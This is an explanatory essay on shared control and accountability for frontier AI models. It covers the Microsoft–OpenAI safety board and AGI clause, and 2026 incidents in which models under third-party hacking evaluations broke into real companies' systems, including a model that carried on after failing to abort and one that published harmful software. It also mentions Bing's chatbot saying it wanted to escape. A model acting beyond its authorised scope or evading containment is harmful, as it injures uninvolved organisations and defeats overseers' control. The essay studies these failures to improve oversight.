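# Joint control and accountability for a frontier AI model run by more than one developer

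## What it takes to run one model jointly

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A single company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, normally builds one and decides alone how to train it, when to release it and when to switch it off. Joint control means that two or more developers share those decisions about the same model. Accountability concerns who must explain the decisions afterwards, to whom, and what is at stake for them.

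The partners would share a file containing the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, train it further, or train away restraints that the original developer put in. A partner with its own copy could therefore do any of this without the other partners' consent, even if the contract forbids it.

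### Building together and running together

Companies have built large models together before. In October 2021 Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion weights, three times as many as the largest earlier model of its type. Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, a post by one manager from each firm, lays out the division of labour in some detail. NVIDIA's software split the arithmetic of each layer eight ways inside a server. Microsoft's software spread the model's 105 layers over 35 groups of processors, so that one copy of the model in training took up 8 × 35 = 280 of them. The two firms assembled the training text and worked out the training recipe together, and the training ran on Selene, an NVIDIA supercomputer. (At two bytes per weight the finished model comes to about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary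 hard disk. Copying was never going to be the hard part.)

The post contains almost nothing about running the model. It warns that the model absorbs stereotypes from its training data and requires proper measures in "any use of MT-NLG in production scenarios", but it doesn't specify whether Microsoft, NVIDIA or a customer must take them. It describes no joint body for releasing or withdrawing the model. This is perhaps unsurprising for a research collaboration, but it means that the best-documented case of building a model jointly offers no lessons about how to run one.

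The nearest recent case is a model that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, developed with Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the two planned to launch the model that week to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SpaceX was already buying Cursor for $60 billion in shares. By December, SpaceX owned Cursor, which had become Grok Build, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Their joint model doesn't test joint control because a shared owner can settle any disputes between the two teams.

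Much more commonly, one firm sells or uses another firm's model. In October 2026 OpenAI agreed to offer its models, including GPT-6 Astra, through Google Cloud, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud's Model Garden*. The same article reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Google just made an unexpected AI deal* quotes OpenAI on pairing its models with Google's access controls and data governance. Those controls affect who can use the models, but neither article reports that Google has a say in what the models are. The supplier can also withdraw. The Standard reports that OpenAI gave notice in August that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and that it relented only under a new agreement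 with stronger protections.

As of late 2026, there is no public sign of a frontier model that two independent developers run with equal authority, though an unannounced contract could exist. There are proposals for a single joint AI project, but none has been carried out so far.

### Nine decisions for two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have trained a model together and now want to run it with equal control. Operational authority, the right to give binding orders about a running system, includes at least nine decisions. A and B have to settle who makes each one before their engineers can know what "equal control" means in practice.

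| Decision | What the holder of this authority can order | If A and B disagree and nothing settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | A change to the weights, with new data or methods | The model stays as it is, or splits into an A version and a B version |
| Behaviour rules | What the model must refuse, and whose instructions it puts first | The model receives contradictory rules |
| Testing | Which dangers to test for, and what counts as a pass | A has a pass and B has a fail |
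| Release | Making the model available outside the two firms | The model stays inside |
| Customer access | Admitting, limiting or cutting off users | A customer whom A has banned comes back through B |
| Monitoring | Reading records of use and searching them for misuse | Each firm assumes that the other is watching |
| Emergency stop | Halting the model at once | The model keeps running |
| Restart | Switching it on again after a stop | The model stays off |
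| Copying or deleting weights | Making, moving or destroying copies | Any copy that remains keeps the model available to its holder |

A and B also need a decision rule, an agreed way of turning two views into one decision. It could be unanimity, a weighted vote, or delegation to one of them. The right-hand column shows why one rule will not work for the whole list. Unanimity between two partners lets either side block an action, like the two-key rule some nuclear forces have used, but this veto protects only against the action it blocks. If the partners deadlock over release, the model stays unreleased, which is the cautious outcome, but if they deadlock over an emergency stop, a possibly dangerous system keeps running while they argue.

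The obvious fix is to let either partner stop the model and to require both to agree to a restart. This is probably the right starting point for a dangerous system, but it lets one partner use a stop as leverage. If B's customers include hospitals or banks, A can stop the model over a commercial grievance and then set terms for the restart. So the partners would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an emergency, how long a stop by one partner lasts, and who reviews the reasons for it, since an emergency stop may have to happen within minutes, while a dispute about further training can wait for weeks.

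Control over one of the nine decisions can also bring control over others. Whoever writes the behaviour rules can make the model refuse so many requests that B's customers leave, and so can limit customer access without having formal authority over it. Whoever controls further training can undo the behaviour rules. Giving five decisions to A and four to B may therefore leave one partner with nearly all the control. Where the weights are held matters most, because a partner with a private copy can bypass the whole arrangement.

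### One superior or a common aim

The classic objection to dividing authority in this way comes from Henri Fayol, a French mining executive. According to Lumen Learning, his 1916 theory of management grew out of a work stoppage that he blamed on poor management. HRM Guide's *Human Resource Management* quotes his rule of unity of command: "For any action whatsoever, an employee should receive orders from one superior ..." Fayol thought that breaking this rule undermines authority, discipline and eventually the stability of the whole organisation. He considered dual command one of the worst faults in management because it makes subordinates hesitate and their managers quarrel.

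His description still fits the engineers on shift when A tells them to stop and B tells them to carry on. A clerk given contradictory orders will usually ask which to follow, but a model may simply produce an output, and A and B may learn only later whose instructions prevailed.

The reference entry *Unity of command* notes that later theorists did not generally accept Fayol's principle. Many people work for a project leader and a department head at once. A narrower version survives, in which each person or system takes orders *on a given matter* from only one superior. A and B can satisfy this version if, for example, A has the last word on training and B on customers. Fayol's principle of unity of direction is harder for them to satisfy. He lists it separately in *General and Industrial Management*, the English version of his book, and it requires one head and one plan for a group of activities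 with the same objective. Dividing up decisions does not give A and B a common plan. If A trains the model for scientific research and B sells it as a companion, each stays within its own powers, but the result may still be incoherent.

The looser alternative is unity of effort, the US armed forces' term for coordination towards a common aim among parties that do not share one commander. AI companies already have some of this. In September, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that, according to OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. Each company still runs its own models, and Lehane's account mentions no power for one company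 to give another orders. Unity of effort can support much ordinary work, but it provides no way to reach a decision when the parties want opposite things, which is when a running model particularly needs one.

### Command in degrees

Militaries have had to deal with shared control in practice, since an air force squadron may fly under a general from another service for a few days and then return to its own. US joint doctrine therefore divides command into degrees. The U.S. Army's *Understanding OPCON* explains that US law gives the fullest degree, combatant command, only to the heads of the large combatant commands, unless the President or the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise.

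Operational control is the next level down. It lets an officer organise the forces, assign them tasks and set their objectives, but supply, discipline and a unit's internal organisation normally stay with the unit's own service. Tactical control is narrower still. An older Army course text, *Joint Staff Organization*, describes it as detailed and usually local direction of movements for a particular mission, without authority over how the force organises itself or over its administration and logistics. In a support relationship, one force helps another without coming under its command. The text also describes administrative control, which covers personnel, supply and services and which an officer can hold without authority over operations.

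Much of this carries over to a model. Operational control would let B decide which products use the model and for what purposes. With tactical control B could direct a group of AI agents through one project, but could not retrain them or touch the behaviour rules. A could support B by lending it testers or spare processors. The firm that owns the data centre would have something like administrative control: it keeps the machines running and gives the model no orders. (It can also pull the plug, of course, which is one place where the military categories flatter the arrangement.)

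Terms like these need precise definitions. The U.S. Army points out that the doctrine does not define "internal organization", even though the limits of operational control depend on that term and officers have used the vocabulary for decades. A contract between A and B would have the same problem with "safety update" or "minor retraining".

A bigger difficulty is that A and B have no common superior. American officers receive their degrees of command from someone who outranks them all and can change how authority is divided when two of them clash. A and B can create a superior by putting the model into a joint company with a single chief executive, or accept one in the form of an arbitrator or a government. Otherwise they must write a contract so good that they never need a superior, which seems unlikely to work.

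### Answering for a joint decision

Once developers have decided who may give orders, they must still settle who answers for them. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a now-standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is any person or body to which the actor owes an account, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

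Some scholars consider explanation and debate enough for accountability, without consequences. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction, even one the forum never uses, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Consequences can include a fine, a ruined reputation or a veto by the forum. Another body may also impose them; for example, an ombudsman may expose a fault and parliament may apply the pressure. Transparency alone is not enough. If A and B publish a long safety report but no one in particular can question them about it, they have not been held to account.

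The definition also distinguishes accountability from control. Control directs conduct in advance, while accountability means explaining it afterward, although people who expect to explain their conduct tend to act with that in mind. The nine decisions above all concern control, so A and B could allocate every one of them perfectly and still be accountable to no one.

When two developers run a model, a forum can have trouble knowing which one to call to account. Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He was writing about the modern state, and a joint model adds a second organisation with its own lawyers and its own account of what happened.

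Bovens sets out four ways a forum can respond, and joint control complicates most of them. The forum can hold the organisation liable as a unit, which works well if A and B have founded a joint company but badly if they have only a contract, since each can then blame the other. It can hold the person at the top responsible and let blame pass down the chain of command, but under joint control there are two such people and two chains. It can make any one member answer for everything, which Bovens considers defensible only in special circumstances, such as a small cabinet that decides together; a joint board of four or five people might come close. Or it can judge each individual by his or her actual contribution. Bovens finds this the most morally adequate approach, and Thompson likewise prefers personal responsibility to the hierarchical and collective kinds, but it requires a record of who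 ordered what.

Thompson returned to the problem decades later in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), which argues that part of the difficulty is how investigators describe the failure. People are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. Nobody meets that test when a disaster is described vaguely, but somebody often does when the description is narrow. "The model caused harm" involves thousands of people, whereas "nobody read the monitoring alerts on Sunday night" may involve two. Thompson's cautionary example is the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame. Its report has sentences such as "information was not shared", and a reformer cannot tell from them whose job to redesign.

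This approach has limits, as Thompson concedes, because the damage from a large failure can exceed what the individuals involved could fairly answer for, even together. His remedy is to appoint overseers in advance, with the specific duty of watching how the organisation divides its work and correcting it. If the structure then fails, everyone knows whose task it was to notice. He admits the irony of addressing the problem by involving more people. For A and B, the overseer would be responsible for the table of nine decisions itself, including settling who makes any new decision that arises.

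Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or suffer a penalty, and it can fall on a party that gave no order. B might vote against a release, lose, and still owe half the damages because it owns half the model. A party can also be held accountable without being liable. A's chief executive might have to explain a near miss to a parliamentary committee, and lose the job over it, even though the incident caused no harm for which A must pay.

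Outsiders who watch A and B can also have different powers. An observer can see and report on decisions but cannot vote or halt anything, while a supervisor can order a correction or a stop. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) insists on this difference for single companies. It argues that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop already lie with different parties, with no structure to connect them, and that no leading laboratory has yet described who outside the company can stop anything. Its model is bank supervisors, who do not depend on the bank for their pay and can move from a question to a warning to an order. The paper argues from older institutions and reports no trial of the idea at an AI company, but the distinction between observers and supervisors does not depend on such a trial. It matters more with two developers because,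 if each can run the model, an order that stops only A leaves B able to keep running it.

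## Microsoft and OpenAI: a joint safety board and the question of who declares AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI have come closer than any other two AI companies to running the same frontier models. OpenAI built the models, Microsoft held rights to them, and both companies sold them to customers. From 2021 they also had a joint procedure for reviewing new models before release. They never had equal control, but they faced several of the problems that equal partners would. Journalists, former staff and a court case have since made some of those problems public.

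### Who trained, hosted, sold and changed the models

The partnership began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in the commercial arm of OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), the deal made Microsoft the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses and required OpenAI to run its systems only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's investment later grew to more than $13 billion. In the quarter ending in September 2026, Microsoft received $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI, nearly 11% of its revenue. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of that was a share of OpenAI's sales and how much was rent for computers.

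OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, and both companies sold access to the models. OpenAI offered them through ChatGPT and its own service for software developers. Microsoft offered them to business customers through Azure and put them into its own products, including Bing Chat, the chatbot it added to its search engine in February 2023.

It is harder to say who modified the models. OpenAI's training gave a model its basic behaviour, but Microsoft could change much of what users saw. For Bing Chat, it wrote instructions that the model received before every conversation, added filters that could block flagged answers, and capped the number of exchanges in a session. Some commentators suspected at the time that Microsoft had also retrained GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Bing Chat, but whether it did is not public.

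Microsoft acquired the rights it would need to run an OpenAI model alone, and it had the data centres from the start. Glenn Lockwood's notes on the companies' October 2025 agreement list the rights Microsoft keeps, apart from those to OpenAI's confidential research methods: the models' architectures, their weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning them (training them further on a smaller set of examples). He found the published wording unclear in places.

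OpenAI decided how to train the models, Microsoft controlled the computers, and each company dealt with its own customers. But they tried to decide together whether a new model was safe enough to release.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Most public information about the joint Deployment Safety Board comes from *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (Microsoft, 2023), dated October 26, which the company prepared for the British government's summit on AI safety. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's processes in 2021 because they expected to need a thorough pre-release review long before any law required one. The board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors and from the Safety and Security Committee that those directors later formed.

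The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model had to go through review before its first release or before its "downstream deployment" (use in a product built on top of it). Staff at both companies then wrote detailed papers for the board on how they had identified, measured and dealt with the model's risks, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and, where they thought it appropriate, outside evaluations. The review also covered what Microsoft calls "model capability discovery" (finding out what the model can do). By October 2023, several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process.

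Microsoft alone then carried out a second review, of the finished product, because a product can have safeguards that the bare model lacks, and its makers need to check that they work. Microsoft also had a Responsible AI Council for difficult decisions, co-chaired by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Of the nine decisions that two partners would have to allocate, the safety board dealt with testing and release. Microsoft's description of the board does not cover who could order a running model to stop, or who could restart it.

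The thresholds are slightly circular. A model's capabilities trigger the review, but discovering those capabilities is part of the review, so someone must first estimate them and decide whether the model is strong enough to send to the board. If that person works for the company that wants to launch the model, the board may not learn about it until the company chooses to disclose it. Microsoft does not explain who made the estimate.

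The passage on the board also omits who sat on it, how many members each company had, and any penalty for launching without a review. It gives no decision rule, so a reader cannot tell whether one company could block a release or what happened if the members split evenly. Microsoft describes a "comprehensive pre-release review process" but never says that a release needed the board's approval. Neither company appears to have published the board's rules, though a confidential agreement may well contain them.

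### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before OpenAI had released the model to the public. The users did not know that they were talking to GPT-4. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in a New Yorker investigation of April 7, 2026, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's summary of their findings, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), says that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the safety board.

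Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention the test at a board meeting, and Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, learned of it informally afterwards. A Windows Central article on Altman's brief removal in November 2023 also reports that he was at the meeting, and adds that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. Neither report gives the date of the meeting or names the person who told McCauley. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told the New Yorker that the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

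Madhyamam writes that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the test at the time, but somebody at OpenAI must have known of the plan in order to advise against it. Perhaps the advice came from staff below the leadership, or perhaps OpenAI objected to a proposal and never heard that Microsoft had carried it out. If Altman knew of the test, he withheld from his directors that their main partner had ignored the company's advice. If he did not, the failure lies with Microsoft, or with whoever at OpenAI knew and kept quiet.

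Microsoft's account changed over time. Fortune (2023) reported in February that users in India had apparently come across Bing's chatbot, under its code name Sydney, months before the public launch. Microsoft told Semafor that month that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The statement may have been true, since the Sydney project was several years old and someone who used the chatbot in 2022 could have been talking to one of several models. But it covered only how the tests began, and readers could easily have thought that no newer model had been involved.

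The New York Times returned to the subject in its reporting on a group of current and former OpenAI employees. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the newspaper's report that they complained of "a culture of recklessness and secrecy". Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam reports that the confirmation came after the New Yorker's investigation, though a second-hand news item is weak evidence for the timing.

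Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company for abandoning its charitable mission, and in May 2026 his lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety there, to testify under oath. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports her testimony that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

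The basic facts are fairly well established, since Microsoft has conceded that the model was GPT-4 and Campbell has sworn that the evaluation had not yet taken place. The claims about OpenAI's earlier objection and who knew what come from the New Yorker's sources, and OpenAI's side has disputed at least some of those claims.

### The disagreement over Bing

A second dispute concerned the public launch of Bing Chat in February 2023. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) relays a Wall Street Journal report from that June. According to the report, OpenAI had urged Microsoft to take its time putting GPT-4 into the search engine because reducing the model's inaccurate and strange answers might take a while, but Microsoft launched anyway. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* gives the same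 account, saying that OpenAI had warned of "inaccurate or bizarre" responses.

The warning proved accurate within days. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Fortune reported that Microsoft and OpenAI both hurried to reassure the public. Although OpenAI had advised delay, it had to help defend the chatbot because the chatbot ran on its model.

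This case differs from the test in India because there is no report that Microsoft bypassed the safety board. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models that went through joint review, and describes extensive adversarial testing with OpenAI before the limited preview of Bing Chat. The board may have cleared the launch over OpenAI's misgivings, or OpenAI may have warned Microsoft's executives but never pressed the warning at the board. Or the board may have passed the model and left the product to Microsoft's own later review. In that case, the procedure would have worked as designed and still let the chatbot through, because its strange answers only became obvious in long conversations with real users.

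The companies may also have disagreed about what testing is for. Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's vice president for consumer marketing, defended public trials that month, saying, "You have to get it out and test it with people." Someone who thinks this way could sincerely regard a small trial in one country as a test before release. That may explain what happened in India, though Microsoft has not offered this explanation publicly. The thresholds applied before a model's "first release", and if the contract doesn't define that term, a partner in a hurry can apply its own definition.

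### Authority or procedure?

The safety board could still have had authority after one skipped review if skipping it had consequences, but the public evidence counts against the board. There is no report that OpenAI suspended Microsoft's access, that the companies tightened the rules, or that anyone at Microsoft had to explain the decision to the board, and Hilton's remark suggests that little happened.

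OpenAI had few good ways to respond. Its strongest option would have been to withhold the next model, but in 2022 it depended on Microsoft's money and could run its systems only on Microsoft's computers, so punishing Microsoft would have put its own computing power at risk. Microsoft was in a more comfortable position, though it needed the models too. The board had no technical control over deployment either. Microsoft could give users in India access to GPT-4 without the board's clearance because nothing in the system checked for that clearance before the model started answering.

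OpenAI may also have been willing to skip a review. At the same trial, Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, contended that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. *Musk v. Altman — Day 8* (Piedmont Exedra, 2026) reports testimony from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert witness. Schizer said a nonprofit's directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was asked to assume that Molo's account was true, and the report does not specify whether the missing review was the joint board's, so the allegation is weaker evidence than the confirmed test in India.

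Accountability failed for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI's directors were the obvious people to demand an explanation, but although they could question and dismiss Altman, they had no such power over anyone at Microsoft. They also relied on Altman to tell them what had happened, and McCauley testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The board had no routine way of learning about safety breaches, and a director heard about this one in conversation after the meeting.

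On this record, the Deployment Safety Board looks like a procedure that Microsoft, and perhaps OpenAI, could skip. It was still worth having because it made the two companies write down a model's risks before launch and agree on when to look for them. Campbell could identify the test in India as a breach only because the procedure required a review, which Microsoft skipped. To give the board authority, the companies would have had to tie its decisions to something they both cared about, such as access to the next model. They did tie large consequences to another decision, but it had little to do with whether a particular release was safe.

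### Who could declare AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, and there is no accepted test for it. The term still had legal force between Microsoft and OpenAI, because their agreements gave Microsoft exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI was achieved.

Until October 2025, OpenAI's board of directors had sole authority to decide when AGI had been reached. TechRadar called the clause "a rather vague trigger pullable by OpenAI alone". The directors had a conflict of interest, because declaring AGI would have freed their own company from Microsoft's exclusive rights. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake, yet AGI had no agreed definition.

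The companies changed this on October 28, 2025. Microsoft's *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The same day, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (2025) puts Microsoft's stake in the corporation at 27%, worth about $135 billion. The companies changed the terms again six months later.

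| | Before October 28, 2025 | From October 28, 2025 | From April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board of directors | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel verifies it | The announced terms do not mention AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Exclusive until AGI | Exclusive until AGI, with rights through 2032 that include later models | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 |
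| Clouds OpenAI can use to sell access to its models | Azure only, until AGI | Azure only for direct access by developers, until AGI | Any cloud |

The panel was an improvement on leaving the decision to one interested party. It worked much like a two-key rule, since OpenAI had to declare AGI and the panel had to confirm it. Neither Microsoft nor the panel could start the process. If OpenAI never declared AGI, or the panel was not convinced, Microsoft's exclusive rights continued. Deadlock therefore favoured Microsoft, whereas under the old clause OpenAI could have ended the exclusivity by itself.

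The announcement stated that a panel of experts would verify a declaration of AGI but, as TechRadar observed, gave little further detail. The public could not see who would choose the experts or what they would do if they disagreed. The contract contained a definition of AGI, which the companies mentioned but did not publish. Another provision gave Microsoft rights to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", and somebody would have had to decide which guardrails were appropriate.

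The negotiators protected themselves against an undecided panel in one respect, by setting an end date for Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, the confidential techniques OpenAI uses to develop its models. Simon Willison, who has traced the clause's history on his weblog, quotes the rule that these rights would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. An undecided panel could therefore delay the end of the rights by only a few years. Willison also quotes a joint statement of February 27, 2026, in which the companies confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged.

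Two months later, on April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, and Microsoft published a matching text. The announced terms no longer mentioned AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is now non-exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI.

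The phrase about technology progress matters most because the companies had spent years on the question of who could declare AGI. They first let one company decide, then designed a panel to check its decision. They eventually tied the terms to dates instead, which no panel has to verify. Two developers who share a model could often do the same. If a contract depends on a judgement that one partner has a strong reason to get wrong, removing that dependence may be easier than finding someone both partners trust to make the judgement.

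Dates cannot replace a safety review, though. Whether a model is ready for users depends on that model, and no contract can settle it four years in advance. The companies named a decision-maker for the question that governed their commercial rights, and later added an outside check. It is a little dispiriting, by comparison, that they never made public what powers, if any, their joint board had over whether a model was safe to release.

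### What remains after April 2026

The panel probably no longer exists, or at least has nothing left to do. Willison treats the April agreement as the end of the AGI clause. But the announcements only summarize a contract and do not mention the research methods, so the earlier provision on those methods may survive. If it does, the panel could still matter until 2030. There is no public record of the panel ever considering a declaration.

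It is less clear whether the Deployment Safety Board still operates. Neither company mentioned it in April, but this is weak evidence that it has closed, because both texts are short lists of commercial terms and might leave out a working safety procedure. Campbell's testimony in May was about past events. No one has announced that the board has closed, and there is no recent account of a model going through it.

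The partnership that the board served has since loosened. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, June 2026) reported that Microsoft was turning to its own frontier models and was now free to compete directly with OpenAI. OpenAI can sell through Microsoft's rivals, and a two-company review board would have no authority over a third company that hosts the same model. Yet Microsoft remains a major shareholder in OpenAI and holds a licence to its models until the end of 2032. If Microsoft again wanted to release one of them to users before OpenAI thought it wise, engineers at both companies would have no published rule for deciding whose view prevails.

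## When one firm's model runs in another firm's systems: the test breaches of 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI shared authority for years over products that both sold. Developers also share authority for a few days at a time, when they hire an outside firm to test an unreleased model and the model acts inside computers that the outside firm set up. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each acknowledged that a model had entered the systems of real organisations during such a test. Irregular, a start-up based in Tel Aviv, was the contractor in all four cases.

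### Four developers and one contractor

Anthropic's tests, the best documented, were capture-the-flag exercises. A model receives a fictional scenario in which it has to break into another machine on a network and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. Developers run these tests without the filters that normally block hacking because they want to measure the model's full capabilities. Containment then depends on the test environment. Irregular's environment was connected to the internet, though it should not have been.

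Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes three cases in which models reached real systems during tests. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into a third company. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

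OpenAI acknowledged in August that one of its models had compromised a website with the same name as the target in Irregular's exercise, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. OpenAI's better-known breach, of the AI platform Hugging Face, was separate, and EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) confirms that Irregular did not operate the environment in that case. Meta's case became public on August 5. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had changed the victim's internal systems. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, as Willison notes on his weblog.

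Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August before Google's confirmation, attributes the public disclosures to one underlying issue in "a single evaluation scenario". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents had its own scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular had already declined to say whether other clients were affected.

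### Two firms, one set of instructions

Anthropic wrote the prompt, which described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Irregular built the machines that Claude would use, chose the fictional company names and controlled the network. Irregular opened an internet connection, which made the prompt's claim about internet access false. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but neither company explains what was misunderstood. Irregular says it opened the connection unintentionally, though it also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers have it.

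Two partners who share a model risk giving it contradictory rules, as happened here on a small scale. In its written reasoning, Claude resolved the contradiction in favour of the prompt for most of each run and treated real systems as simulated. The instructions were also incomplete. Irregular says that they included the internal addresses where the model would find its target, while Anthropic says that none of its prompts specified which systems were in scope. Both statements can be true, because giving a model its target's address does not tell it which other systems are off limits.

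The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time for someone to notice the breaches. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its security drive that spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

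Irregular says in its defence that the logs of a hacking test look suspicious from beginning to end. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and clients typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. All of that makes the job harder, but as Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record, "this is essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

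On August 10, Texas congressman Greg Casar and 21 colleagues asked Anthropic whether it had verified its partner's environment, why Irregular had not detected the breaches, and when Anthropic could have halted them (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). On September 2, Casar complained that Anthropic still had not told him who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs (Casar, 2026). This is probably the most important open question about the case, since each firm may have left the job to the other.

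### Stopping, finding out and telling the victims

Either firm could have stopped the tests at any time, but nobody knew there was a reason to until Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on July 23. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations that day, and Irregular disabled the affected exercise.

When something did interrupt the models, it was mostly luck or somebody else's security. The registry's own defences removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. The research model quit when its reasoning identified the target as real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript. The early Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abort its task and couldn't. A joint operator would do well to give the model a working way to stop and call for help.

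Neither firm's routine checks uncovered any of these incidents. Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21. It started its review on July 23 and by the next day had identified three incidents in 141,006 runs, the earliest about three months old. The January incident took about seven months to surface because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator it had asked to investigate, so the prospect of outside review seems to have helped even before METR had read anything.

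Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's duty to report an incident begins when it knows about the incident, and that this search shows how expensive it can be to find out. A smaller developer could hardly have afforded a search of this size.

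On July 27 Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations it then knew were affected. By the time it published its account, it had reached only two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. By September it had notified everyone affected. Irregular says it also made sure the affected parties knew, and The Record wrongly criticised Irregular's post for omitting this. The public accounts do not make clear which firm would have had to notify them if the other had not.

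Irregular, which had built the test environments, learned of the problem from a customer. Anthropic identified the three incidents on a Friday and told Irregular on the Monday. Irregular was also running tests for Anthropic's competitors, and it has since said that models from several customers had targeted the same real domain. Each developer sees only its own model's transcripts, so only Irregular was in a position to see that pattern.

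### How each company assigned the fault

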